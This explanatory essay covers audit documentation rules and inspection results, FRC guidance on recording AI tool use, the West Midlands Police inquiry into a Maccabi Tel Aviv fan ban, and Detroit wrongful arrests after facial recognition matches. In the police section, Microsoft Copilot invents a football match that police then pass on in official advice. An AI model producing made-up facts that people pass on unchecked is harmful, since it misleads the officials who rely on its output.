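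AS 1215 now gives auditors 14 days after they release their report to close the audit file, down from 45. Bramwell's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* says the shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter papers improperly. After the deadline, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a paper must give their name, the date and the reason. The firm keeps the file for seven years. Under ISA 230, auditors usually have 60 days to close the file and must keep it for at least five years, according to Learnsignal's *ISA 230 Audit Documentation*.

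An audit programme lists the planned steps, and staff initial each one as they finish it, much like ticking a box. In explaining its standard, AS 1215, the PCAOB said that initialled steps should be supported by proper documentation. The tick would fail that standard, while Reyes's record of the 200-metre claim would nearly pass, lacking only the name of a reviewer.

### Outside evidence and the client's word

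Another PCAOB standard, AS 1105, ranks audit evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside it. Original documents rank above copies, and evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence obtained indirectly. Asking the company's staff is never sufficient by itself. To check that a company has €10 million in the bank, an auditor therefore writes to the bank instead of accepting the finance director's printout.

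The reliability of an outside confirmation depends on how it reaches the auditor. In December 2003 Bank of America disclosed that a letter in its name, confirming about €3.95 billion in an account of a subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, was a forgery. Because confirmations can be forged, auditing standards require auditors to control the exchange themselves, from sending the request to receiving the reply.

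### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year, choosing most of the audits by risk and some at random. Its most widely quoted result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence to support it. The table shows firm-by-firm results for the American arms of six international networks, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

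| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All six | 34% | 26% | 13% |

Results are worse across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, which had a deficiency rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

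British inspectors use four grades, from good to "significant improvements required". The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of the 116 audits inspected got one of the top two grades, the same share as a year earlier. Three got the bottom grade, down from ten. At the six largest firms, the share in the top two grades rose from 74% to 83% over five years. At the other firms, the share was 46%, based on only 13 audits. The British and American percentages are not comparable, because the regulators grade differently and choose different audits.

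The most common serious findings in Britain concerned impairment testing, which checks whether an asset such as a factory is still worth what the accounts say. Inspectors found fault in 49% of the audits where they looked at it, usually because the auditors had not tested the managers' assumptions hard enough. When the firms investigated why their audits fell short, one recurring cause was that auditors had relied too heavily on the previous year's work. A well-kept file can therefore contribute to an error if next year's team copies it instead of checking again.

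### What a deficient file proves

A deficient file doesn't prove that the accounts are wrong. If an auditor never confirmed that a company's customers owed it money, the customers may still have owed it. The 2025 inspections of the six firms covered 312 audits, of which 39 were deficient, according to the firms' individual results. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counted only one restatement (a correction of published accounts) connected with the 312 audits. But a company corrects its accounts only after someone finds the error, and a weak audit makes finding it less likely.

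A clean file doesn't prove that the accounts are right. Inspectors examine only selected parts of each audit. At Deloitte, for example, they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits. They mostly read the file and question the audit team, and don't normally go back to the company's bank or customers, so a convincing forgery in the file could mislead them as well as the auditor. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, also warns that inspection reports measure compliance and don't comprehensively assess a firm.

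### The sudden improvement of 2025

The four largest audit firms had a combined deficiency rate of 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The rate was 26% in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% and later to 8%. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. He points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB also lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant. Kramer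 suspects that the new board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. He admits this is speculation, and the law keeps the draft reports confidential.

The SEC can change inspection findings. Earlier in 2026, the PCAOB revised one published inspection report after an SEC decision, but this doesn't show that anything similar happened to the Big Four's reports.

British inspections are a partly independent check, because the FRC uses its own staff to inspect the British firms in the same four networks. The FRC also found progress over five years, but little change in the latest year. This suggests that the long-term improvement is real, but it doesn't settle whether the American drop is. The British firms had less room to improve suddenly, because at least 89% of each firm's inspected audits had already reached the top two grades the year before.

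Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000, and EY's at 1 in 6,000. He says in footnotes that Claude calculated both figures and that he checked them, and he offers the working to anyone who emails him. This is unusually open, but the report itself gives readers only his assurance that the figures were checked. A standard one-sided test comparing 18 deficient audits out of 64 with 3 out of 64 gives about 1 in 5,800, which supports the EY figure. The test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish better auditing from a change in how inspectors chose or judged the audits.

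### Papers revised before the inspectors came

In June 2019 the SEC fined KPMG's American firm $50 million over an earlier attempt to improve its poor inspection results. Senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, from a PCAOB employee and from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. KPMG staff then reviewed the working papers for audits on the lists and revised some of them after the firm had issued its opinions. In some cases the 45 days then allowed for completing the file had not run out, so the changes could look like routine work to complete it.

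Some of this extra work may have uncovered real gaps, but investors already had the auditor's opinion by then. The inspectors would have read files prepared for them and learned little about the untouched ones. A sample can show what the other files are like only if the people who keep them don't know which files will be inspected.

Shorter deadlines reduce this problem but don't remove it. A system log probably helps more, because it can show when someone last changed a paper, whatever date is written on it.

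### Recording what an AI tool did

The FRC has written detailed guidance on how the documentation rules apply to AI. FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) divides the paperwork in two. The firm keeps a central record of how it developed or chose each tool, tested it and trained people to use it. The file for an individual audit may then need to cover only:

- what the tool does and why the team used it
- its version and settings, and the data or prompts that the team entered
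- how the team made sure that the data were complete and accurate
- how the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work

The guidance isn't binding. According to it, too much documentation can take time away from the audit itself, and a team may be able to record less about a research tool if it checks all the output against the cited sources. This makes sense for the decision on Ms Halloran's allowance, because the version of the tool matters little once Reyes has opened the consultant's letter. The version still matters to whoever has to fix the tool.

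Other allowances are riskier. A team that runs a tool several times may use its judgment to decide whether to document every run or only the last, but a reader who sees only the last can't tell whether earlier runs gave a less convenient answer. The file may not need to mention tools that draft working papers, provided an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion without that mention.

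That second allowance matters more now because some firms use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write the documentation, according to the FRC's 2026 review. Writing a reason used to take effort, so a written reason was some evidence that a person had thought about the question. A language model can produce a plausible reason for a check that nobody made, and a reader who doesn't open the source may accept it.

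The FRC followed up in March 2026 with *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which also covers systems that carry out several steps with some independence. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC calls this the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance includes two worked examples that treat human checking very differently.

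In one example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes and cites the passage behind each point. The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She records that she used the tool and how its output affected her later work and conclusions.

In the other case, a tool scores sales contracts for risk, and the team tests only those above a threshold. The file lists the contracts selected, the warning signs in each and the tests the team carried out. By default, nobody reviews the tool's classification of each contract, so if it misses a risky one, the file may not show the error. The main safeguards are the firm's testing of the tool before release and the team's alertness to signs that it is misjudging risk.

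The FRC's web edition of this guidance carries a notice that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human has verified the result. The notice directs readers to the official version. In the web edition, one sentence about customising models stops halfway.

Firms know less about whether such tools make audits better. FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest British firms approve automated tools of all kinds, including AI. All six tested the tools before release, but none formally measured their effect on audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically to manage licences. Their answers date from 2024, so practice may have improved since. The 2026 guidance says that monitoring a tool's performance and its effect on audits may be valuable, but doesn't require it. EY credits technology and staff together for its American results, so its explanation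 doesn't show the effect of technology alone.

### Ritual or safeguard

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, set out the best-known criticism of this approach in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). It is hard to observe how good an audit is, partly because many accounts would have been sound without one, so people judge audits by their procedures and paperwork. Power argued that organisations respond by producing whatever an auditor can check, and that auditors shift from examining the activity to examining the organisation's system for controlling it. As a result, the public gets reassurance whether or not anyone has looked closely at the facts.

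The KPMG case fits this account, and so do the hospital signatures that nurses gave without an independent check. Regulators are also moving in the direction Power described. The FRC now puts more weight on each firm's system for managing quality, and the PCAOB has been discussing inspections that draw more on these systems. But the FRC insists that a quality system should be more than a set of documented procedures, and it still inspects individual audits.

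Research suggests that inspections can improve audits as well as produce records. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some from countries that let PCAOB inspectors in and some from countries that did not. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. However, countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, and auditors who expect an inspection might issue more warnings just to protect themselves.

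Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) addressed that second objection in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* They found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies, auditors became more likely to criticise the controls of clients whose accounts contained errors. This change is hard to explain by better paperwork alone. Power may still be right about the parts of an audit that inspectors can't easily judge from a file, such as how hard the auditor pressed the finance director.

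### Readers, samples, deadlines and penalties

Audit files differ from a ticked form in several ways, and no study has separated the effects of these differences. The most important is probably that an outsider may read the files, because otherwise nobody would notice a late addition or impose a fine. Lamoreaux's results suggest that even the possibility of an inspection has an effect, which is consistent with the experiments in which people did better when they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their decisions.

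Sampling keeps the amount of reading manageable. The PCAOB read only 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, but it could have chosen any audit. Such a sample is better for deterring deficient audits than for measuring how common they are. Even if the PCAOB had chosen entirely at random, EY's three deficient audits out of 64 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so KPMG's eight don't establish that its audits were worse than EY's.

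A deadline also limits how much staff can rewrite the file once they learn that somebody will read it. The case for the 14-day limit rests on this reasoning, because the limit is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

Penalties give firms a reason to act on what inspectors find. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm hasn't dealt with them satisfactorily within 12 months. It published such criticisms again in September 2026. But fines have become rarer. BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025* reports that American regulators' financial sanctions against auditors fell by 66% that year, to $17.9 million. If weaker enforcement leads to weaker audits, corrections to published accounts may show it within a few years. Inspection results might not, because the PCAOB both enforces the rules and writes the inspection reports.

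## The West Midlands Police inquiry

In early 2026, police inspectors and members of Parliament examined the evidence behind a decision to keep supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, out of a match in Birmingham, England. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. Some of the force's written evidence was false, and some of that false evidence came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

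The match was against Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the police and the fire service, advises the club on safety at its ground. The police were most worried about the disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi had played the Dutch club Ajax. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, the official Dutch accounts broadly agree that some Maccabi fans caused trouble first and that a violent, antisemitic response from some local people followed.

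The other main account is a letter to the Home Secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, who led the police inspectorate at the time. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave preliminary findings based on about 200 documents and 20 interviews.

### From an AI search to a ban

For a large event, British police put a "gold" commander in charge of strategy and a "silver" commander in charge of the detailed plan. Guildford (2026), a letter from the chief constable of the time, describes how the AI output entered the planning. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The search produced a match against West Ham United that never took place. The silver commander received the result by email the same day, and it went into his plan. The intelligence manager repeated it at the first gold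 meeting on 17 September, when the force was still planning to host the away fans.

That changed after 1 October, when Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson spoke by video to the Dutch commanders who had policed the Ajax match. Nobody recorded the call. Wilkinson took notes by hand, told the silver commander about the call the same day and briefed the gold commander the next morning. He typed the notes into an email on 9 October and did not keep the originals.

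On 7 October the silver commander told the advisory group that the force would prefer no away fans. Two days later the group's chair wrote that there had been "challenge" to this proposal and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied by letter on 10 October that the Dutch had used 2,000 police, that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities, and that "people were thrown into the river". The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. It did not specify which statements, and some of its evidence on the use of Copilot is confidential.

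The group met again on 16 October and advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The Prime Minister publicly called this the wrong decision. The gold commander then asked for another meeting, and the chair asked the force for a written report of its evidence. The West Ham match appeared in that report, which the group considered on 24 October.

The invented match was in the force's internal plan for weeks before the ban but did not appear in its written advice until afterwards. The other AI-derived claims reached the chair six days before the ban.

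| Date | What the force gave the group | Accuracy, according to Cooke | AI material identified so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Spoken briefing | No material errors, apart from one discrepancy about burned flags | None |
| 10 October | Letter | Some false statements; unbalanced | Some claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October (ban) | Spoken briefing | Did not repeat the letter's errors | None |
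| 24 October | Written report | Repeated the letter's errors and added others | The West Ham match; some claims about Maccabi's fans |

The two spoken briefings were more accurate than the two documents. People usually expect the opposite, because a writer has time to look things up.

### How 1,200 officers became 5,000

The reported number of Dutch officers changed from one document to the next. The letter of 10 October and the force's own records of its call with the Dutch commanders both gave about 2,000. The force's written report for 24 October gave 5,000 "over a number of days", and Cooke found nothing to support this. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. They said they had mentioned 5,000 during the call, but as the number of officers they understood French police to have used in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team.

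The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave a different explanation at a hearing on 6 January, calling 5,000 a "professional assumption" about what three or four days of policing would have required (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He acknowledged that nobody had checked it with the Amsterdam police.

The force presented its assumption as a fact about what the Dutch had done. An estimate of that size is not absurd, since 1,200 officers working on each of four days would have worked 4,800 shifts, but that is a count of shifts rather than officers. The Dutch figure may also be incomplete, because a report from the mayor of Amsterdam, which another witness read out, did not yet count many officers who had worked overtime.

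If the report had named a source beside each figure, its writer would have had to put either "Dutch commanders, 1 October", which would have conflicted with the force's own record of the call, or "our estimate", which would have shown the advisory group that the figure was a guess.

### Errors that all pointed the same way

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. Two were the West Ham match and the 5,000 officers. The other six also concerned Amsterdam.

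| What the force wrote | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
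| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions one assault on one driver; fans also damaged other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or put more of the blame on Maccabi's fans. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, all seven would have gone the same way only about once in 64 times. That figure is rough, because Cooke chose the examples and several may share an origin. The pattern still fits his diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, it can occur without a machine, though a chatbot can produce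 material that seems to support the belief.

The claim about the river reversed what had happened, presenting a victim as a group of attackers. The force could have discovered the error without a new source, because the official Dutch reports it had reviewed during its planning gave the correct version.

### The checks that nobody made

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for testing such material, but some of the information in the written report never went through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

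Someone needed to check the Copilot result against a list of past fixtures. Involving intelligence staff alone would not have been enough, since the force's intelligence manager ran the search and passed on the result. Staff had looked elsewhere because the national police database on football held nothing about Maccabi playing in Britain.

West Midlands Police also spoke to only one foreign police force. Maccabi had played in other European countries since the Amsterdam match, but the force apparently did not ask the police there how the club's fans had behaved. The national football policing unit tried twice, without success, to reach the Israeli police through the Foreign Office. Unlike another officer reading Wilkinson's email, a second foreign force could have been an independent source on how Maccabi's fans behave.

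### The approvals that came anyway

According to Cooke, the most senior level of the force approved the written report. When an MP asked who had signed off the decision, the Home Secretary replied that the final decision on the force's recommendation was the chief constable's (Vaz, *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*).

A council official told MPs that the partners in the advisory group had also approved the decision unanimously on 16 October. A few days later, the national football policing unit reviewed the decision at the force's request and judged it reasonable. Guildford attached that review to a letter to the policing minister (West Midlands Police, *CC Letter to Sarah Jones MP*), in which he assured her that the force based its decisions on "robust and credible information and intelligence".

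These approvals relied heavily on one source for what happened in Amsterdam, so they were less independent than they appear. Chief Constable Mark Roberts, who led the review, told the Home Affairs Committee that he based his judgment on the Dutch information "as provided to the peer review", which meant the force's version of the call. The advisory group also relied on the force. This is close to circular reporting, with official approvals in place of news reports.

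Roberts disputed that the Dutch account lacked corroboration. He said everyone agreed that someone had ripped down a Palestinian flag and that there had been a disturbance around a taxi and appalling chanting. The reviewers had also noted conflicting accounts of who attacked whom, and their preferred option for the future was to admit a limited number of Maccabi fans. They had therefore exercised some judgment of their own, but they did not go back to the Dutch commanders to check the most important claims.

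The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, did no better. On 1 December he told MPs that he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. The Home Affairs Committee pointed out that in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted what the force had told the advisory group.

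Council officials argued that the advisory group could not have challenged the police. Richard Brooks, the director responsible for the group, said it was not competent to reinterpret police evidence, just as it could not re-examine fire safety advice. That argument is fair for judgments about risk but less persuasive for plain facts, because anyone at the meeting could have looked up whether West Ham had played Maccabi. The Committee similarly pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record, but it also concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge evidence on politically sensitive matters.

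### What the recordings settled

Cooke could judge the spoken briefings because the council had recorded the meetings. The minutes were a poor substitute for the recordings. Brooks described them as summaries of two-hour meetings with more than 30 participants, and MPs complained that the minutes contained almost none of the police evidence.

The minutes of 7 October recorded a police judgment made "in absence of intelligence", and several MPs took this to mean that the force had recommended the ban without any intelligence. Guildford replied that the silver commander had been talking only about Aston Villa's fans, and the full sentence in the minutes does end with "no concerns with villa fans". Without the rest of the sentence, and without a recording, the MPs might have blamed the force for a failure that never happened.

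The recordings also make it harder to overstate the force's errors. They show that on the day of the ban its officers did not repeat the false statements from the letter, and that the group discussed protest and public safety as well as the fans' past behaviour. Cooke adds that the errors would nevertheless have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. A recording of the meeting cannot show how much those errors influenced them.

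### What the lost notes made unknowable

Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said on 1 October or how Wilkinson had understood it. There was no recording, the documents and the interviewees' accounts differed, and the handwritten notes no longer existed. The surviving record was an email that Wilkinson had written eight days after the call.

The original notes might have shown whether Wilkinson wrote down 5,000 and whether he put "Paris" beside it, though they would not have settled everything, because they were one participant's record. They would also have predated 9 October, when the chair asked for a clearer rationale and Wilkinson typed his email. Nothing published shows that the request prompted the email or influenced its content, but a reader who has only the later version cannot rule that out.

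Wilkinson told MPs that nobody took minutes because the call was a conversation between "policing peers", and that he wanted the honesty such conversations allow. People may well speak more freely when nobody is recording them. But once the call became the main reason for an exceptional ban, somebody could have emailed the Dutch commanders a summary and asked them to correct it, which would have given both sides an agreed record while their memories were fresh.

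Even a remark that both sides accept needed context. The force told MPs that the Dutch police had said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police agreed that they had said this but explained that they meant the disorder and confrontation between the fans and local people, not the fans' behaviour alone.

Cooke also found a wider problem with record-keeping. His inspectors received no evidence that officers had made notes at the time for a number of key documents, and some officers had written their records long after the events.

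### Two denials of AI use

Guildford twice told MPs that the West Ham error had not come from AI. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them, "We do not use AI", and said that an officer had used Google because the football database held nothing. He had told the police inspectors the same. Another interviewee told them clearly that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

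Guildford said he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January. He wrote to the Committee three days later to correct his evidence and apologise. A football officer had indeed searched Google, but the intelligence manager had also used Copilot.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford did not know about Copilot on 6 January and did not intentionally mislead it. But other people in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The Committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

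Guildford had brought a note about AI to the January hearing and relied on what colleagues had told him. His denial had the same weakness as the advice it concerned, because a senior person vouched for a statement without seeing the evidence. The email containing the search result was by then four months old. It is unclear from his letter whether that email, or the silver commander's plan, named Copilot as the source. If they had, every later reader would have had a reason to check the match, and Guildford could have answered the question in December.

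*Police admit overstating Maccabi fan ban evidence* reports that the force later blocked Copilot on its systems and began reviewing its AI policy. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot had been unauthorised. Blocking Copilot may prevent this particular error from happening again, but a false statement from an ordinary web page could have passed from email to plan to report in the same way.

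In October 2026, another investigation concerned a Derbyshire detective's use of Copilot. A single case cannot show how often police officers use such tools or how well they check the output.

### Justification written after the decision

The Home Affairs Committee criticised the advisory group for accepting the force's recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The committee concluded that this gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence, to the extent that false claims were made".

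The order of events supports this. The force stated its preference on 7 October after a broadly accurate briefing. Its evidence became less accurate when it had to justify that preference in writing, and less accurate still after a public row about the ban. This resembles the defensive bolstering that Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found in people already committed to a position. By 24 October the force was defending a decision that the Prime Minister had attacked, so it was much more committed than any laboratory participant.

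But the invented match does not fit the Committee's explanation. The Copilot search was on 5 September, when the force still expected to host the fans, so nobody ran it to justify a ban. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara made this good argument to MPs, although he also told them, wrongly, that nobody had used AI. The argument does not cover the AI-derived claims in the letter of 10 October, because the published documents do not establish when someone searched for those.

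The chair's first request, for a clearer rationale a week before the group gave its advice, is also easy to defend, because asking for reasons before a decision is normally good practice. But the force had already chosen its answer. He might have done better to ask for material the force already held, such as the notes of the Dutch call and the source of each claim about Amsterdam. On 9 October Wilkinson may still have had his handwritten notes.

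The later request, for the written report, came after the ban. The chair called the 24 October meeting a "wholly fresh consideration" and asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". By then Maccabi had declined its tickets, so a different decision would have had little practical effect. A fresh decision would also have needed someone other than the ban's advocates to gather the evidence.

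Putting the justification in writing helped outsiders find the force's errors, although it did not prevent them. Someone leaked the report, and in late November, about two weeks after the match, *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about its contents and published their denials. If the force had only briefed the group aloud, the errors might have stayed hidden. The leak also did harm, since the report contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have removed.

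### Real risks, and no finding of malice

The ban could still have been justified even though evidence for it was false. Cooke was satisfied that the match carried a high risk and that the force had recognised this. The force expected large protests, and a terrorist had attacked a synagogue in Manchester on 2 October. In early September the force had also received intelligence, in which it had high confidence, of a call among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match.

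That intelligence concerned danger to Maccabi's supporters, yet the force's evidence to the group, and its public statements after the ban, concentrated on danger from them. Someone who knew about both dangers might still have recommended a ban, or might have preferred to bring a small number of fans in by coach under police protection. The group had less chance to weigh those choices because, as Cooke put it, the strength of the police case left its members "little or no option".

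It is harder to judge how much the AI output mattered. The invented match was a minor background detail that involved no claim of disorder, and Guildford called the search that produced it "completely irrelevant" to the decision. The AI-derived claims about Amsterdam are more serious, because the force's view of Amsterdam tipped it towards a ban. But the force had stated its preference before it sent those claims to the chair, and nobody has published which claims they were. The evidence supports the conclusion that AI output contributed to false advice, but it does not show that the group would have decided differently without it.

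Cooke described the imbalance in the force's communications as carelessness rather than deliberate distortion. He saw no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced any individual officer. The Home Affairs Committee found no evidence of a conspiracy, but could not rule out that political pressure had played a part, partly because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group.

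Poor record keeping extended beyond this operation. In *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, Joyce (2026) reviewed 27 completed audits of the force and its commissioner's office and named weak record keeping as a common root cause of the problems they found. The audit of information governance received the lowest of four grades. Joyce still concluded that "reasonable assurance can be given" about the force's controls overall. Her team had done no audit work on the Maccabi case, though she took the published findings into account. A general opinion like this may be sound but reveal little about whether anyone checks the facts in a particular briefing.

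### The conduct notices of August 2026

Guildford retired soon after Cooke's letter. On 26 August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) said it had told him, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence.

The IOPC saw an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, the more serious category. It is investigating whether Guildford failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report, and whether the senior officer who led its preparation failed to make sure it was accurate. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The IOPC is investigating the other two officers for possible misconduct, including a lack of balance in how they described Maccabi's fans.

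The IOPC describes the report of 24 October as having "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans, but the group had advised the ban eight days earlier. This matters for assigning responsibility, because an officer may be at fault for a false report even if the report did not cause the ban.

These are allegations. The IOPC has stressed that the notices do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow. As of early December 2026, it did not appear to have announced whether anyone has a case to answer.

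## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

In Birmingham, several public bodies endorsed one police force's account without checking it separately. Something similar can happen when facial recognition software suggests a suspect, because the people who confirm the suggestion may all be judging the same resemblance.

### From an image to a lead

A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, sends it to specialists. In New York, they compare this "probe image" with stored arrest and parole photographs, according to a complaint by the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. Facial recognition software measures the faces and ranks the stored photographs by similarity to the probe image. An analyst looks through the closest candidates and, if one seems to match, sends the detective a name.

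Facial recognition software can suggest somebody who looks like the suspect even if the suspect is not in the database. Detroit's police form warns that a result "will always be false" in that situation. Police policies therefore tend to treat a match as a lead. New York's policy calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest", as quoted in *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Probable cause is the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest.

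### Why a witness tends to agree

Police often follow a match with a photo line-up. They show a witness the matched person's photograph among several "fillers", pictures of people who are not suspects. If the witness picks the matched person, the case file seems to contain two sources, the software and a person who saw the crime.

Suppose a thief has never been arrested, so his face is not among the 500,000 in the database. The software finds an innocent man who looks very much like him. An officer puts that man's photograph beside those of five fillers, chosen to fit a rough description such as "heavily built, in his forties". A witness who remembers nothing and guesses would pick the innocent man one time in six. A witness who remembers the thief fairly well, but not well enough to tell the two men apart, would pick the innocent man far more often, because he looks the most like the thief.

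A line-up can test a lead from a fingerprint, because a man wrongly matched by fingerprint has no particular reason to look like the thief. After a face match, a line-up largely repeats the search, which already selected the man for his resemblance to the thief. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the result a "rigged lineup". Gunn and colleagues' model put the chance of a biased line-up at 1%, but some bias is very likely after a face search.

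### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in October 2018. Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which matched it to the photograph on Williams's expired driving licence. A security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft, then picked him out of six photographs. The line-up did not add a second source, because the contractor and the software both relied on the same footage.

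The police had not established where Williams was at the time of the theft. He later found a video that he had posted on Instagram at about that time, while driving home from work. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

Williams sued, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and law students at the University of Michigan. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, evidence from his lawsuit and later cases showed that the city had no policy on facial recognition when police used it in his case, and had not trained officers in its dangers. The police department said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that general policies on technology, identifying suspects and making arrests had applied, and that it had since written a facial recognition policy with three independent sign-offs.

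Those sign-offs did not end the problem. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the police chief announced further changes in August 2023, after a woman said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The ACLU says that in all the known wrongful arrests in Detroit, police put the software's candidate in a photo line-up and a witness picked that person.

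### What Detroit agreed to

In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 without admitting liability. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the agreement, the new police rules and the forms that officers must complete.

| Stage | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Search | Only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion |
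| Match | Two examiners and a supervisor sign off |
| Line-up | Reliable independent evidence against the suspect first; witness must have seen the culprit in person; officer showing the photographs doesn't know who the suspect is |
| Arrest | Reliable evidence beyond the match and the line-up; written approval from two commanding officers |
| Charge | Police give the search forms to the prosecutor |

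Under these rules, police could not have searched for the watch thief's face, and the security contractor could not have viewed a line-up.

The three sign-offs on a match have the same limit as the EU's two-person rule, because everyone who signs compares the same two faces. The agreement also bars police from putting the photograph that the software found into the line-up. This helps a little, since a man may resemble the thief in one picture and not in another, but he may also resemble him in both. The requirement for independent evidence before the line-up matters more, because if the police already have a fingerprint, for example, a witness's choice is not their only support for the match.

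On the forms, an examiner must include the original probe image and any edited version, and list anything that makes the image unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. The examiner must also say how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database. If there were five and the software picked out only one, a defence lawyer could argue that the resemblance came from the angle or the lighting.

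The form's section on further evidence is weaker. It has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint match, phone records, social media and witness statements, followed by "approved" or "denied" and a signature. It doesn't require a description of what the evidence showed, although the warrant request may include one.

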